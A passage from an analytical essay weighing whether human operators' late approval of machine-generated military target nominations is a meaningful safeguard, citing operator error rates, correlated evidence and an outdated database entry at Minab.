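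Defenders of late approval can reply that removing it removes the last independent check. Even Operator B stops 31 of every 100 invalid nominations. The software in use may lack cues that could in principle be built into a model, and a person who is less accurate than the machine can still catch some of its errors if the two make different mistakes. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much evidence the operator and the machine share. In the earlier invented comparison, the machine and operator together did better than the machine alone with a stricter cut-off when their evidence was independent, but worse when it had a correlation of 0.5.

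Santoro's alternative also has weaknesses. Watching for systemic failure is a vigilance task with even rarer signals than invalid nominations. Operators would also need the results of individual decisions to notice that the software was getting worse, and a unit that stopped reviewing individual targets would have fewer of them. Monitoring overall patterns would probably miss a single outdated database entry like the one in Minab. Better design could have prevented that error by linking the 2019 record of changes to the targeting database. A reviewer with the 2018 commercial image and enough time to study it could also have caught it.

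Late approval is hard to defend as the main safeguard when operators have 20 seconds and see only the software's own picture. It is much easier to defend when they have several minutes, a separate source of evidence and the authority to refuse. Before replacing it, a unit should show, on the same set of known errors, that the redesigned software alone lets through fewer invalid targets than the software and its operators do together, without losing more valid ones.
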